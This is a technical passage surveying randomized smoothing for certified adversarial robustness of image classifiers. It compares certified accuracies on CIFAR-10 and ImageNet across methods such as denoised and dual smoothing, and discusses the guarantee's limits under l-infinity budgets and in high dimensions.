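Unlike adversarial training, noise training takes little extra time. Lecuyer and colleagues measured an overhead of 1.5% per step. But it lowers clean accuracy. The figures below give clean accuracy, then certified accuracy at four radii, in per cent for Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks.

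| σ | Clean | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 22 | 8 |
| 1.00 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 22 | 14 |

Each of these certificates has a small chance of being wrong because of sampling error. Entesari and colleagues' curvature certificates, which need no sampling, reached a certified accuracy of at most 31.6% at a smaller radius of 0.42.

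On ImageNet, the best certified accuracy was 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0, measured on 500 images. Clean accuracy was 67%, 57% and 44% for noise levels of σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. The paper's summary table attributes the result at radius 2.0 to σ = 0.5, but the sampling cap rules this out. At that radius, the detailed results show 0% for σ = 0.5 and 19% for σ = 1.0, so the matching clean accuracy is 44%, not 57%.

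### Later results and their ingredients

In 2019, Salman and colleagues combined smoothing with adversarial training by attacking the smoothed classifier during training. This improves certificates but requires the extra computation that noise training avoids. In 2020, they also introduced denoised smoothing, which cleans each noisy copy before an ordinary classifier sees it. Carlini and colleagues later used a diffusion model, a generative network trained to remove noise, to do the cleaning. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) lists two certified accuracies on ImageNet for each approach: 45.0% and 28.0% for adversarial training, and 54.3% and 29.5% for diffusion denoising. It also reports that diffusion denoising took about eight times as long as plain smoothing, and presents a method 9 to 12 times faster than diffusion denoising.

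A single noise level forces a choice between small and large radii, as the CIFAR-10 table shows. Choosing σ separately for each image would avoid this, but an attacker's change to the image could then change σ too. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) shows that this severely weakens the guarantee in high dimensions. In 3,072 dimensions, the typical length of the noise is 27.7 for σ = 0.50 and 30.5 for σ = 0.55, each with a spread of only about 0.4. The two distributions hardly overlap, so the votes under one can't be used to infer much about the votes under the other.

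*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) avoids the comparison by requiring σ to stay constant near each image. A second smoothed network chooses σ from a short list, and its own certificate guarantees that the choice will not change within some radius. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the total failure probability is the sum of the two individual ones.

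The table compares certified accuracy in per cent. For the 2019 networks and the diffusion denoiser, it gives the accuracy at the best noise level for each radius. The dual smoothing results come from one system per dataset, with a fine-tuned classifier. Sun and colleagues measured the last two columns with 10,000 samples per image, a tenth of the number used in 2019.

| Dataset and radius | Cohen, 2019 | Diffusion denoiser | Dual smoothing |
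|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 43 | 57.0 | 45.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.75 | 32 | 38.2 | 34.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.25 | 17 | 19.5 | 17.8 |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 49 | 64.4 | 60.6 |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 37 | 52.4 | 48.0 |
| ImageNet, 2.0 | 19 | 24.0 | 17.0 |

Sun and colleagues report relative improvements of up to 20% over an earlier method that also varies the noise, but a defender who knows the relevant radius in advance does better with a fixed noise level at every radius in the table. Some of the gains since 2019 also come from larger models. On ImageNet, the denoiser has 552 million parameters and the classifier that follows it has 305 million, and every noisy copy passes through both.

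With 10,000 samples on a newer graphics card, a CIFAR-10 certificate took 14 seconds with fixed noise and 23 with dual smoothing. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of this computation with a formula. They approximate the network's feature extractor with a linear function around the image, derive the distribution of the noisy logits and sample from an approximation to it. They report that this is up to 494 times faster on small devices and doesn't require training with noise. However, their confidence bound covers the error from sampling the approximation, but not the difference between the approximation and the real network. The formula assumes small noise, whereas smoothing uses noise far larger than the perturbations it guards against, so their certificates need a separate argument that the approximation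 is safe.

### What the guarantee leaves out

A certificate guarantees that the prediction stays the same within a given radius, but that prediction may be wrong. A wrong prediction can even receive a large radius if the classifier assigns most noisy copies of the image to the same wrong class. The guarantee does not apply beyond the radius, and a small rotation of the image usually changes the pixels by more than that, although other researchers have extended smoothing to rotations and translations.

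An attacker can also try to make the classifier abstain. Cohen and colleagues point out that a perturbation just inside the certified radius can make the vote almost a tie, so that the classifier abstains. The same class would still win an ideal vote, but a system that needs an answer has failed.

*LipNeXt* (2026), which develops a deterministic certificate, also objects to the failure probability. It argues that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is unacceptable for security-critical uses, and that reducing it takes many more samples. The second claim is overstated, because cutting the failure probability to one in a million lowers the cap only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ with 100,000 samples. Repeated submissions, which Lecuyer and colleagues also mention, are a more practical risk. With fresh noise each time, a 0.1% chance of failure per submission becomes a 63% chance of at least one failure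 over 1,000 submissions.

### The l-infinity limit

Smoothing certifies a Euclidean radius, and few images have one large enough to cover the usual per-pixel budgets. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 8/255 requires a radius of 1.74, and dual smoothing certified 8.8% of images at 1.75. The leading RobustBench model keeps 73.71% accuracy under attack at 8/255, but this accuracy is not certified. On ImageNet at 224 pixels, a budget of 4/255 requires a radius of 6.1, twice the largest for which Cohen and colleagues gave results.

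Changing the shape of the noise does not solve the problem. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, studied a broad class of distributions that add independent noise to each pixel value. For an image with d values and any norm p above 2, the largest radius they can certify shrinks at least as fast as

1 / d^(1/2 − 1/p)

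For l-infinity this is 1/√d, the same factor as in the conversion from Euclidean length. Going from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet multiplies d by 49 and divides the per-pixel guarantee by 7 if σ stays the same. Among the bell-shaped distributions known as generalised Gaussians, ordinary Gaussian noise is within a constant factor of the best, and uniform noise does worse. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) proves a related limit for every smoothing method that uses only the probability of the correct class.

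Cohen and colleagues had partly answered this for photographs by noting that larger images tolerate more noise. Doubling an image's height and width lets a classifier average each two-by-two block of pixels before classifying, so it can use twice the noise and certify twice the Euclidean radius. But the larger image also has four times as many values, so this construction leaves the per-pixel (l-infinity) guarantee unchanged.

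Another reply is to collect more information than one probability per class. The worst-case linear classifier with a probability of 0.9 at σ = 0.5 would have a probability of 0.74 at σ = 1.0. If the probability measured at σ = 1.0 is 0.85 instead, the network cannot be that classifier, and a larger radius may be provable. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) lists double sampling and reducing the dimension of the input among the proposed remedies. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) cites work that obtained larger radii from the slope and curvature of the class probabilities. Using the extra information can be slow, and one method that computes many such quantities is 100 times slower than those that use only the class probability.
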